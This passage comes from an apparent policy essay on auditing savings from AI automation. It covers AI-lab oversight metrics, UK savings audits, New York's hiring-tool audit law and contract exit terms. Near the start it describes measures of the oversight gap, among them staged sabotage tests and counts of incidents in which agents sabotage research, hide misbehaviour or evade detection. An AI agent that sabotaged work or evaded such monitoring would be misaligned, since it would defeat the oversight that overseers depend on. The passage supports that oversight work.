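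AI laboratories face a similar choice in their own research, where AI agents now write code and run experiments. They are under more pressure to work fast than to save money. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers largely judge agents by speed, accuracy and the amount of work done, and treat human oversight as a separate matter.

OpenAI says its research organisation runs 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. Popular AI (2026) points out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that this figure measures how long agents run, not what they discover. Estimates of saved staff time have a similar weakness.

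In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (March 2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed 14 measures for laboratories. They are most concerned about the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. The gap can widen even if people check as much as before, because agents produce more work to check or because each decision carries higher stakes. It can also narrow, because agents leave detailed logs and a laboratory can monitor them continuously, which would be unacceptable with human staff.

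Six of the measures deal most directly with oversight:

| Measure | What the laboratory records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight red-teaming | Share of staged sabotage attempts that its checks detect | Staged attempts may not resemble real ones |
| AI in high-stakes decisions | Staff answers about AI's part in decisions such as releasing a model | Staff may understate AI's part |
| Researchers' time | Share of working time that goes on each activity, including reviewing AI output | Time doesn't show the quality of a check |
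| Oversight retrospectives | Share of AI-produced work with defects, for each level of review | Nobody may discover the defect |
| Subversion incidents | Number and severity of real attempts to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | Agents may avoid detection |
| Permission lists | Actions that agents may take with and without human approval | Practice may differ from the list |

Chan and colleagues recommend reading the measures together. Suppose a laboratory records 12 subversion incidents in a year when its checks detect 60% of staged attempts. The true number of attempts is perhaps 20. The next year it records six incidents, but its checks detect 20% of staged attempts, so the true number is perhaps 30. Someone looking only at the incident count would conclude that attempts had halved, when they had probably increased. Both estimates may be too low if real attempts are harder to detect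 than staged ones.

AI companies publish only some of the 14 measures. Chan and colleagues note that several already report how well their models perform research tasks and how they behave in tests for misalignment, such as deception and sabotage. Anthropic also published results from a staff survey about whether its model Claude Opus 4.5 could replace a junior researcher.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) covers how the company's researchers divide their time, what they think of AI, and the company's use of agents relative to labour costs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, includes the company's own measurement of how well people oversee its agents, along with AI's share of research and the allocation of computing power.

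OpenAI therefore publishes one of the six oversight measures, researchers' time, and Anthropic publishes something related to several of them. For the others, Chan and colleagues describe work laboratories still have to do, such as defining a high-stakes decision or building a system to track defects. An earlier post, also called *Research acceleration*, says that people at OpenAI still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. This offers assurance about high-stakes decisions but doesn't measure AI's part in them.

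The easiest measures to collect may not be the most useful. Chan and colleagues consider permission lists, time records and surveys about high-stakes decisions the most practical places to start. Oversight retrospectives take the most effort, but they track the oversight gap directly. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic calls computing power "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. The way a laboratory divides its computing power indicates how much research it has automated, but it doesn't measure how well anyone checks that research.

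Performance tests have limits too. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, publishes results from testing them on research tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that AI systems' research abilities are getting harder to measure.

Commercial secrecy also limits what the public can learn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could collect sensitive measures in confidence, including subversion incidents and AI's role in high-stakes decisions, and perhaps publish industry-wide totals.

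### When to reduce review

A serious objection is that an organisation can reward oversight too much. If an office earns points for reviewing cases, it will review some that don't need review. Claimants then wait longer, and reviewers who approve hundreds of correct decisions in a row may stop paying attention.

The office should count the cost of delay as well as the cost of mistakes. Suppose each review delays a payment by two days, and each day costs the claimant £2. A review then costs £12 instead of £8. The best number of reviews on the error curve falls from about 49,000 to 39,000, so an office that ignored delay would carry out about 10,000 too many.

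A level of review that was right last year may also be too high now. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

People can approve fewer of an AI system's actions without losing control of it. *Anthropic Measures AI Agent Autonomy in Real-World Use* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's research on its coding agent, reports that experienced users give the agent more autonomy but also monitor it actively. In the study, Anthropic favours policies that help people intervene, rather than rigid controls.

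The office needs a rule for cutting review that doesn't depend on how much it wants the money. Let *u* be the highest error rate that is plausible given a random sample, *q* the catch rate, *k* the full cost of a wrong decision and *c* the full cost of a review, including delay. The office may reduce review of a type of case when

*u* × *q* × *k* < *c*.

If the catch rate is 75%, each mistake costs £360 and each review costs £12, *u* has to be below about 4.4%. If the office uses the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval for *u*, it could meet this condition by finding no mistakes in 70 cases, one in 110 or two in 150. The rule requires much more evidence where mistakes do more harm. If each mistake costs £5,000, *u* has to be below 0.32%, and the office would need about 940 cases without a mistake.

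A manager could abuse the rule by making review worse. If hurried reviewers catch only 10% of errors, each review prevents little harm, and the rule seems to justify ending review. The office should therefore apply the rule using the catch rate its reviewers achieve with enough time and the right documents. If they still catch very little, the office has good reason to drop that form of review and look for a better check.

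The office could apply the rule like this:

1. Choose the type of case and the sample size in advance. A team that keeps sampling until it gets a lucky run will cut review too soon.
2. Draw the sample and decide its cases afresh, as in the test of reviewers.
3. If the result meets the condition, halve the review share instead of ending review at once.
4. Each month, re-examine 100 random cases that nobody reviewed, and restore the old level if four or more are wrong. If the true error rate is 1%, this will cause a false alarm about one month in 50. If the rate has risen to 5%, it will catch the rise in about three months out of four.
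5. Restore the old level and start again when the system, the law or the mix of cases changes substantially.

The office should apply the rule separately to each type of case, because an average can hide large differences. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting several hours without human help. It also reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, the computations that produce new models, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, or running a finished model. A laboratory that set one level of review based on the 46% average would probably check the training-run work too much and the inference code too little.

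Until the office has enough data, it can base the level of review on each action's risk. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest automating low-risk actions, having a person confirm medium-risk ones after seeing the evidence, and requiring independent verification for high-risk ones.

The shutdown gate applies even if the office stops reviewing most cases, because a system's accuracy on ordinary days doesn't show that staff could take over. Handling a day's 40 urgent cases by hand would take 15 hours, so the office needs at least two full-time caseworkers who stay in practice.

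## Auditing the figures

An office usually produces these measures itself, and its managers may lose money or staff if the results are bad, so someone else has to check the measures. But a well-known criticism of auditors is that they often check the wrong thing and that their checks can damage the work they audit.

### The critique of audit

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, made the best-known version of this argument in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors of large companies can't check every transaction, so they came to rely on testing the company's own controls. From the 1980s, British governments extended auditing to hospitals, schools and universities, and this practice spread with it. An auditor might ask whether a hospital has a procedure for reviewing its mistakes, but not whether its patients got the right treatment.

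Power thought organisations respond to audits in one of two ways. Some set up a unit to satisfy the auditors while everyone else works as before. A benefits office could hire a compliance officer to write a policy on human review that no reviewer reads. In others, the audit takes over the work, and reviewers spend much of their 15 minutes on a case filling in a form to prove they reviewed it. Power also noticed that a failed audit rarely discredits auditing, because people usually respond to a scandal by demanding more audits.

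Marilyn Strathern, who also restated Goodhart's law, explains in *Audit Cultures* (2000) why people find audit hard to oppose. Audit combines financial efficiency with values most professionals share, such as openness and responsibility, so a lecturer who objects to a teaching audit seems to have something to hide. The book is a collection of essays, mostly about universities. Many of the contributors were academics whose own universities faced such audits, so they knew the subject well but weren't neutral.

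The philosopher Onora O'Neill was more concerned with professional judgment. In *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, she argued that detailed rules and targets were making doctors, teachers and police officers answer to regulators at the expense of the public. Such rules also encourage people to choose whatever is easiest to defend. A caseworker who believes that a claimant's untidy payslips are genuine may still follow the system's recommendation to refuse the claim, because agreeing needs no explanation. O'Neill still wanted accountability, but she wanted professionals to have some freedom in how they work and to answer for that work to independent people with the time and experience to judge it.

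None of these writers measured how often audits fail. Services can also fail when nobody audits them. Between 1991 and 1995, about 30 to 35 more babies died after heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary than would have died at a typical English unit. A public inquiry found in 2001 that each of the national bodies had assumed another was monitoring the quality of the unit's work. Without an audit, an office that reports a false saving may never have to correct it.

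### The audits of British savings

The British government has teams of specialists, called functions, that help departments with work such as procurement, debt collection and fraud prevention. In 2022 the Cabinet Office began publishing how much these functions had saved. The Government Internal Audit Agency (GIAA), which audits departments from within government, checked the figures before publication. The National Audit Office, which audits government for Parliament, examined the first two years of those checks in *Cabinet Office functional savings* (2023). The Cabinet Office published a third year's figures in *Government efficiencies and savings (2022/23)* (2025).

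| Year | Cash-releasing savings | Other savings | What GIAA rated | GIAA's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020-21 | £3.4bn | None reported | Each saving | 29 |
| 2021-22 | £3.4bn | £1.0bn | Each function's savings as a group | 21 |
| 2022-23 | £6.4bn | £0.1bn | Each team's savings as a group | 16 |

GIAA's change of method in the second year is close to what Power described. In the first year it examined the evidence for each saving. It then moved towards checking how each function calculated and approved its savings, though it still tested samples.

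The checks did remove some doubtful savings. The counter-fraud function claimed savings on economic and serious organised crime but didn't give GIAA the data or the method behind them, so the Cabinet Office left them out. The government's communications service had measured its savings against a worst-case forecast for Covid advertising, which made them look larger. It dropped that forecast after GIAA objected.

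The debt function reported a benefit of £445m without deducting the fees of the company that collected the debts. It told GIAA that it couldn't separate the costs, and the Cabinet Office published the gross figure with a note. The £1bn of other savings came from Spotlight, a tool for checking applicants for government grants, and the grants function hadn't verified the data that departments entered into it. A year later, the grants function credited Spotlight with only about £7m of such savings, and the Cabinet Office gave no reason for the fall. The fall doesn't prove that the £1bn was wrong, because a new method or a different mix of grants might explain it.

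GIAA also didn't examine whether a saving had made services worse or raised costs elsewhere in government. The Cabinet Office hadn't asked the functions to assess costs elsewhere, because it thought this was not always possible or proportionate. A function could therefore get a good rating for a saving that raised another department's costs. Most functions received "moderate", the second-highest of four ratings, which means some improvements are needed.

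The split between cash-releasing and other savings is less clear than it looks. The technical note to *Government efficiencies and savings (2022/23)* lists £45m of avoided data-breach costs and £12.4m of avoided litigation costs among the savings that the Cabinet Office counted as cash-releasing. Yet the National Audit Office had reported that the commercial function's own method classed avoided costs as non-cashable. More than half of the £6.4bn was either extra debt collected by HMRC or one-off proceeds from selling property. Both bring in cash, but neither figure measures a fall in the cost of running a service.

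The technical note also states that GIAA was engaged to audit £4.8bn of savings, although the Cabinet Office published £6.5bn as audited. The note doesn't explain the difference.

Officials defended the exercise before MPs in January 2024. In the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2024), Sir Alex Chisholm, then head of the Cabinet Office, calls the figures "pretty robust" and points out that the department published only savings with one of the top two ratings. His finance chief adds that the total was too low because it left out £2.8bn that commercial teams inside departments had saved in 2021-22. The committee agreed that the true savings might be much higher, but its *Government savings* (2024) also asks for assurance that departments hadn't counted savings twice or moved costs elsewhere.

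The government has since replaced the exercise. Little (2025), Chisholm's successor, told the committee that the January 2025 publication would be the last of its kind and that functions would now follow the Treasury's efficiency framework. Under that framework, finance teams should record any effects on other departments, a step the Cabinet Office had not required.

Independent checking may be weaker, however. The committee had asked the Treasury to agree with the National Audit Office how to check the savings in departments' annual reports. According to a Treasury paper, the Financial Reporting Advisory Board's *Proposal for the inclusion of efficiency savings into the Annual Reports* (2025), the National Audit Office will not substantively audit those figures or give an opinion on their accuracy. It expects departments to have processes that prevent cost-shifting and harm to outcomes.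 A savings figure can therefore appear in the same volume as a department's audited accounts even if no one outside government has tested it.

Gareth Davies, head of the National Audit Office, has warned that planned savings have too often failed to materialise (Markson, 2025, *NAO boss*). But Civil Service World's *Government efficiency plans could be more ambitious, says NAO boss* quotes him calling the latest plans "more soundly based" than earlier ones and arguing that government should aim for much more than 5%.

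### New York's audits of hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool.

The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.7 (35 ÷ 50). American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and still comply.

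Few audits have appeared. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Some of those employers had no relevant vacancies, and the 267 with open jobs in the city accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) searched for longer and found 44 reports by November 2024, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. More than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, though not all such software falls under the law.

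One reason is that employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* explains that the law covers only tools that play a predominant role in decisions, so an employer whose managers play that role is exempt. An employer might claim exemption because a recruiter approves the tool's choices, even if the recruiter spends only seconds on each. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer with no published audit is breaking the law, is exempt or doesn't use such a tool. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

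Some employers avoided the tools altogether, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. Those that kept using them faced little risk of enforcement, and Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote their paper. In December 2025, the state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. The city promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Even when handled well, complaints are a poor way to find breaches, since rejected applicants may not know that an employer used a tool.

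The city has a similar problem with its own systems. A separate state audit, which City & State (2026) reported on in August, found that the city relied on its agencies to disclose which AI tools they use.

The published audits also show less than they appear to. An employer may rely on data pooled from other companies, so its audit may include few or none of its own applicants. About 16% of the reports used test data, and some auditors generated applicants' scores at random. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

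In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a tool assessed *n* people known to belong to a group and selected *s* of them, and *x* applicants are unidentified, the group's true selection rate lies between

*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*).

Both limits assume that all the unidentified applicants belong to the group. Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 known women and half of the men, which gives the women a ratio of 0.9. If another 50 unidentified applicants were all women, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.27. On this assumption, 70% of the ratios the researchers examined could have been below 0.8. They consider the assumption unlikely, and when they assumed instead that the unidentified applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

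### How to audit an AI saving

An auditor of an AI saving needs more specific instructions than New York gave, including a duty to examine the decisions themselves. Suppose the office that runs System B reports a saving of £900,000 and an error rate of 1.5%. (The audit results below are invented.)

The auditor starts with the accounts. The office assumed that manual decisions used to cost £12 each, or £1.2m a year, but the ledger shows that it spent £1.14m. That reduces the saving to £840,000. The auditor should also correct any understatement, since an office may report a smaller saving to get an easier target next year.

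Next, the auditor draws 400 cases at random from the list of applications received, because the office's list of completed decisions may leave out claims that staff recorded as withdrawn. Experienced caseworkers from another office decide the cases afresh without seeing the original results. This also answers part of O'Neill's objection, because people who understand the work are judging it. The caseworkers find that 14 of the original decisions, or 3.5%, were wrong. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 2.1% and 5.8%, so the office's figure of 1.5% is almost certainly too low.

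The old manual process got 2% of cases wrong. The new system gets 3.5% wrong, which adds 1,500 mistakes a year. To find out what these cost other public bodies, the auditor follows the sampled cases into the records of the appeals tribunal and the local council. This can be slow, because departments often don't know what drives their costs, according to the National Audit Office's *Government urged to improve cost data to help boost public service productivity*. If the records support the earlier estimate of £60 a mistake, the extra cost to these bodies is £90,000 a year. At £300 a mistake, claimants lose another £450,000.

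| What the figure includes | Saving |
|---|---|
| The office's calculation | £900,000 |
| Actual past spending | £840,000 |
| Costs to other public bodies | £750,000 |
| Claimants' losses | £300,000 |

The last figure is very uncertain. With only 400 cases, the result could range from a saving of about £800,000 to a loss of about £500,000. If 3,000 cases gave the same error rate, the estimated saving would be between roughly £40,000 and £520,000. The larger sample would cost £36,000, or 4% of the reported saving, which is reasonable for a deployment of this size. Small offices that use the same system in the same way could share a sample.

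The auditor should interview reviewers without their managers present and ask how long they spend on a case and what happens when they disagree with the system. Colleen Taylor, the compliance officer who raised concerns about Robodebt, could have described those concerns to an auditor.

The people affected are harder to reach. The auditor should choose them at random from everyone the office refused, because those who complained are unlikely to be typical. Suppose the auditor rings 200 people, 120 answer, and 24 of those say they gave up on a claim they still believe was valid. That is 20% of those who answered, but the true share of the 200 could be from 12% to 52%, depending on the other 80. People who have lost their phone or their home may be the least likely to answer, so the auditor should try to reach some of the 80 by letter or through an advice centre. The auditor should also have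 a caseworker check the files, because people may be mistaken about whether their claim was valid.

Finally, the auditor tests whether the controls work:

| Control | What the office can show on paper | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers catch mistakes | Training certificates | Plants known errors among ordinary cases |
| Reviewers can overrule the system | A written policy | Follows 20 overrides to see whether the final decision changed |
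| Claimants can reach a person | A phone number on the letter | Rings it at busy times with an ordinary problem |
| Managers approve changes to settings | Signed forms | Compares the live settings with the approved ones |
| Staff can work without the system | An emergency plan | Has it switched off for a day without warning staff |

Paperwork still has some value. Auditors who carry out New York's bias audits argue in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) that an employer needs sound governance and a risk assessment before a statistical test can be rigorous enough. An auditor can also learn from a signed form what the setting was supposed to be. Power's criticism applies when the auditor accepts the form without checking the actual setting.

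### Who should pay, and what to publish

Under Local Law 144, employers hire their own auditors. An auditor who reports bad results may lose the client to one who is easier to satisfy. Gerchick and colleagues describe an auditor that declared tools to have "passed" even when most applicants' demographic data were missing. They found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. This doesn't prove the auditor was biased, since employers could have avoided publishing bad results by giving up the tool.

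In Britain, the Cabinet Office commissioned GIAA and agreed the terms of its work, which left out costs to other parts of government. Whoever commissions an audit can limit what it finds by narrowing its scope, without influencing the auditor's conclusions.

The office and its supplier should therefore not choose the auditor or set the scope of the audit. They could still pay for it, through a levy on every deployment that reports savings above a certain size. A finance ministry could collect the levy but shouldn't control the audit, because it also benefits from large reported savings. An audit body that answers to the legislature is a better choice. It could audit the largest deployments every year and a random selection of the rest, so that every office knows it might be audited.

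The auditor should be paid a fixed fee. Paying a share of the savings confirmed would encourage the auditor to be lenient, and paying a share of the errors found would encourage it to concentrate on expensive cases, as Medicare's recovery auditors did. Changing auditors every few years would make it harder for one to become too close to the office it audits.

The audit body should publish the office's figure next to its own, separating cash-releasing savings from freed staff time and one-off gains from recurring ones. It should also give the sample size, the range of uncertainty, the number of missing cases and any costs it didn't examine. A list of earlier recommendations would show which ones the office had carried out. The Cabinet Office produced no action plan for GIAA's first 29 recommendations, and had counted nine of the next 21 as complete by the time the National Audit Office reported.

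Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for New York's audits and found that some employers or auditors had replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address. They recommend a central public register, permanent copies of past audits, and a standard machine-readable format that identifies the tool's version. The register should also list every office that uses an AI system but claims exemption from audit, with its reasons. New York's law doesn't require this, so nobody can tell how many of the missing audits should exist.

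Some material should stay private, including claimants' details and the planted cases, which would be useless once reviewers had seen them. A supplier may also have trade secrets. But the error rate and the audited saving are not trade secrets, and a contract should not let the supplier withhold them.

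## Deciding what to extend, change or close

Publishing an audited saving changes little if the office would have kept the system anyway. The selection claim also assumes that savings influence which systems organisations keep. Looking at why organisations closed systems is a natural way to check this.

### Why governments have closed systems

Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, found 61 cases of governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand pausing, cancelling or banning an automated decision system. They collected the cases in 2020 by asking experts and searching news reports and official documents. They then studied 12 in detail, including Robodebt. These were the commonest reasons:

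| Factor in the decision | Cases, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| Officials doubted that the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Official concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership problems | 6 |

Most cases had more than one factor. The legal actions include nine bans passed by city councils, mostly on facial recognition. Cost has no row of its own, but the first row may include some closures over cost, since officials could call a system ineffective if it saved less than they expected.

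Of the 61 systems, 31 were already in use when they closed. The press had been critical in 17 of those cases, and 18 closures resulted from a government review or legal challenge.

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 systems that critics wanted to end because of the harm they did or might do. Owners had abandoned 24 of them, usually by choice, and 16 were still in use. Publicity could end a system quickly. Oregon's human services department had been piloting a tool that screened child-welfare calls for four years, but halted it two weeks after an Associated Press story. Going to court took much longer, and lawyers for disabled people in Idaho spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts before they won a settlement over an algorithm that had cut home care.

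Neither study can show whether savings protect a system. Redden and colleagues looked only at systems that governments had stopped, so even if all 61 had saved very little, the systems that survived might have saved no more. Johnson and colleagues did include survivors, but they chose systems that critics had attacked and didn't compare savings. Few owners explained why they abandoned a system, and the researchers suspect that financial projections influenced some decisions without being stated. Both studies also depend heavily on public sources. A council that quietly drops a chatbot because it saves too little won't make the news, so the studies probably overstate the role of protest and understate the role of cost.

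Protest and litigation show that savings aren't the only thing that matters, but they usually come after people have been harmed, and they depend on those people finding one another. Claimants who never learn that an algorithm refused their claims are unlikely to organise.

### Pilots stopped and scaled since 2025

Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026) reports that Britain's science and technology department said in May 2026 that it had closed four AI pilots. They included Redbox, which helped officials summarise policy, and Caddy, a chatbot for Citizens Advice staff. The department closed them even though the minister, Ian Murray, wrote that the pilots had shown AI could make work more efficient. Several had been overtaken by products anyone could buy, and he wanted their developers to work on social housing and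 education.

The Independent reported in January 2025 that the Department for Work and Pensions had dropped at least six AI prototypes. They included Aigent, which summarised evidence for disability payments, and A-cubed, which helped jobcentre staff advise jobseekers. The department had recently presented both as successes, but the projects ran into problems with scalability, reliability and testing, according to Tech Monitor. The department had learned little from the successful trials about whether it could rely on the tools in ordinary use.

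The same department has kept a fraud-detection model whose measured savings are small. The model flags risky requests for advances on Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, and an official reviews each flagged request. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the model directly saved less than £5m in three years. The department hasn't disclosed what the model cost. It has admitted that the model flags foreign nationals disproportionately often and needs retraining. It defends the model as three times better at identifying fraud risk, and says its wider controls have prevented far more fraud. Officials either expect more from the model in future or are keeping it for reasons other than its measured savings.

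Evidence of savings may matter more when a department decides whether to expand a pilot. In *The Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (2025), the Government Digital Service (GDS) promised to quickly halt projects that underperformed and scale up those that worked. Ten months later, in *What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (2026), it reported that scaling had been slow. Teams struggled to produce early evidence of value, and procurement and poor data also held them back. GDS now plans to support fewer, larger projects. That should reduce duplicated work, but a large project is harder to close, and officials will have fewer alternatives to compare it with.

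The failure rates that consultancies publish are much weaker evidence. Gartner, a research and advisory firm, predicted in June 2025 that organisations would cancel more than 40% of projects using AI agents by the end of 2027. That is a forecast rather than a count of actual closures. In surveys of companies, respondents may not be typical, and each can define failure differently. Redbox, for example, saved time but didn't survive, so it could count as a success or a failure. Firms that sell advice on AI projects also benefit when clients worry about failing.

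A proper test would start with a list of every AI system in use on a given date, with each system's audited saving, error rate and review share. Three years later, researchers would check which systems were still running. If those with larger savings had survived more often than others with similar error rates, savings would probably have influenced which systems were kept. Britain's public register of algorithms, which had 125 entries in April 2026, could supply the list if departments added those figures and recorded closures.

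### The error in picking winners

A department that does choose by savings will tend to overestimate the winner, as in the earlier note-taking example. Suppose it runs 20 pilots that each truly save £100,000, and its measurements have random errors with a standard deviation of £50,000. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the largest of the 20 will be about 1.867 standard deviations above zero on average. The best-looking pilot will therefore appear to save

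£100,000 + 1.867 × £50,000 ≈ £193,000.

The overestimate grows with the number of pilots. The winner of five would appear to save about £158,000, and the winner of 50 about £212,000. The lowest-ranked pilot's savings are underestimated in the same way. Among the 20, that pilot will appear to save only about £7,000, and a department that closes it on that evidence will lose a tool as good as the winner.

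The remedy is to measure the winning pilot again before expanding it. The error in the second measurement is unrelated to why the department chose this pilot, so the second figure will average £100,000. The department should use the second figure alone. Averaging the two would give about £147,000, because the first is inflated by the luck that made the pilot win.

Suppose expansion is worthwhile only if a pilot saves at least £150,000. None of the 20 pilots actually saves that much, but there is a 97% chance that at least one will appear to. If the department measures that pilot again, there is only a 16% chance that the result will reach £150,000. A single repeat could still easily give anything from £2,000 to £198,000. Averaging four independent repeats would halve the standard deviation to £25,000.

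The repeat measurement must be able to give a different result. If the pilot relied on a survey with no option for lost time, a second round of the same survey will also fail to record it. Someone else should time the work, preferably in a later period because some effects fade, as WISeR's effect on injections did.

Measuring savings more accurately can also make departments more likely to choose systems with less human oversight. Suppose one system truly saves £20,000 more than another because it has fewer reviewers. If the error in each measurement has a standard deviation of £50,000, the system with fewer reviewers will look better in about 61% of comparisons. If the standard deviation is £10,000, it will look better in 92%. If the harm those reviewers prevent is worth more than they cost, a department that measures savings more carefully but still ignores mistakes will choose the worse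 system more often. The department needs to measure both savings and mistakes.

### Why a bad choice persists

A repeat measurement may show that the department chose badly, but by then it may be expensive to stop using the system. Caseworkers who used to decide claims by hand have found other jobs, and those who stayed are out of practice. Catalini and colleagues add that experts may help to train their own replacements by turning what they know into data, which they call the "Codifier's Curse". If the supplier owns that data, the department may have to pay for expertise that its own staff provided.

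Contracts can also keep a failing system in place. In Indiana, an automated welfare system wrongly cut thousands of people off from food stamps, Medicaid and other benefits. Redden and colleagues report that the supplier still expected the state to honour the contract, and the two fought a long and expensive legal battle. In the Australian state of Victoria, administrators spent heavily on adapting an American health-records system before abandoning it.

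Budget rules can make the problem worse. A British government review quoted by Pinsent Masons, a law firm, found that financial pressure often leads departments to prioritise short-term savings over long-term investment and neglect maintenance. A department that has put off replacing old software for years may have no practical alternative when it wants to close a system.

In an invented example, an office with three years left on a contract finds another system that costs the same and would prevent £200,000 more harm a year, or £600,000 over the three years. To switch, the office would have to spend £240,000 training caseworkers to cover the gap and £150,000 converting records that only the old software can read. It would also owe the old supplier £250,000 while paying the new one. Switching would therefore cost £640,000, which is £40,000 more than the value of the extra harm prevented,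 so the office is right to keep the worse system.

If the original contract had capped the exit fee at £50,000, and the supplier had kept records in an open format that cost £20,000 to transfer, leaving would cost £310,000 and the switch would be worthwhile. Even with these terms, an office whose savings metric counted only a sixth of the harm would value the switch at £100,000 and stay.

The office has most power to get such terms before it signs. The most useful ones are:

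- **The contract ends unless the office renews it.** Someone then has to make a case for keeping the system.
- **The office can leave cheaply if the system fails.** The contract should define failure by an independent sample of decisions, so that the office doesn't have to prove fault in court.
- **The office owns its records.** These include claimants' files, the system's outputs, the settings and every correction reviewers made. Another supplier should be able to load them, and the office should test this once a year.
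- **The supplier must help with the handover.** It keeps the system running at the same price for, say, six months, so that payments don't stop.
- **The office can inspect how the system reaches its results.** Los Angeles County rejected a child-welfare tool after a pilot because it couldn't see how different factors affected families' scores.

Suppliers will charge more for a contract that is easy to leave, because they have less time to recover their set-up costs. The extra charge is a cost of oversight, and buyers who score tenders on savings alone will penalise bids that include it.

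### Cost and speed at the AI laboratories

Buyers who choose by cost also influence the companies that build the underlying models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, promotes its new models for professional work at lower cost. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks models partly by the cost of completing a task. It reports that GPT-6.2 Sol does about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra at roughly 15% of the cost per task.

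The most informative calculation of how human checking affects AI's speed and cost is now old. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals in 44 occupations to set tasks based on their own work. Other experts then compared the models' results with a professional's, without being told which was which. The OpenAI researchers also compared speed and cost on 220 of the tasks. They first divided the expert's working time by the model's, then added to the model's time the time an expert needs to check the result and redo the task if it isn't good enough.

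| Model | Share of tasks where experts preferred its work | Speed against an expert, unchecked | Speed with checking and redoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times |

GPT-4o looks fastest when nobody checks its work, but an expert who used it and checked the results would take longer than one working alone. Counting the checks also reverses the ranking by cost.

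The figures for GPT-5 show why. An expert took 404 minutes on an average task, the model took about four and a half, and checking took 109. The expert then had to redo 61% of the tasks, so the expected time was

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes.

The same method gives a cost of about $307 a task, compared with $361 for the expert alone. The model accounts for only 76 cents of the $307. Making it 85% cheaper would save 65 cents, while skipping the check would save $86. A manager who wants further savings will therefore consider cutting the check.

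The calculation underrates GPT-5 in some ways. When experts preferred the human version, they often still rated GPT-5's work as acceptable, and someone would normally check a professional's work too. But the calculation also favors GPT-5 by assuming that the checker spots every result that needs redoing, although experts comparing the same work agreed only 71% of the time.

The calculation also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures, or up to 1.8% of all tasks, as catastrophic. A wrong diagnosis is one example. At that upper rate, if checkers missed a quarter of these mistakes, an average loss of about $12,000 per missed mistake would cancel the $54 saved on each task.

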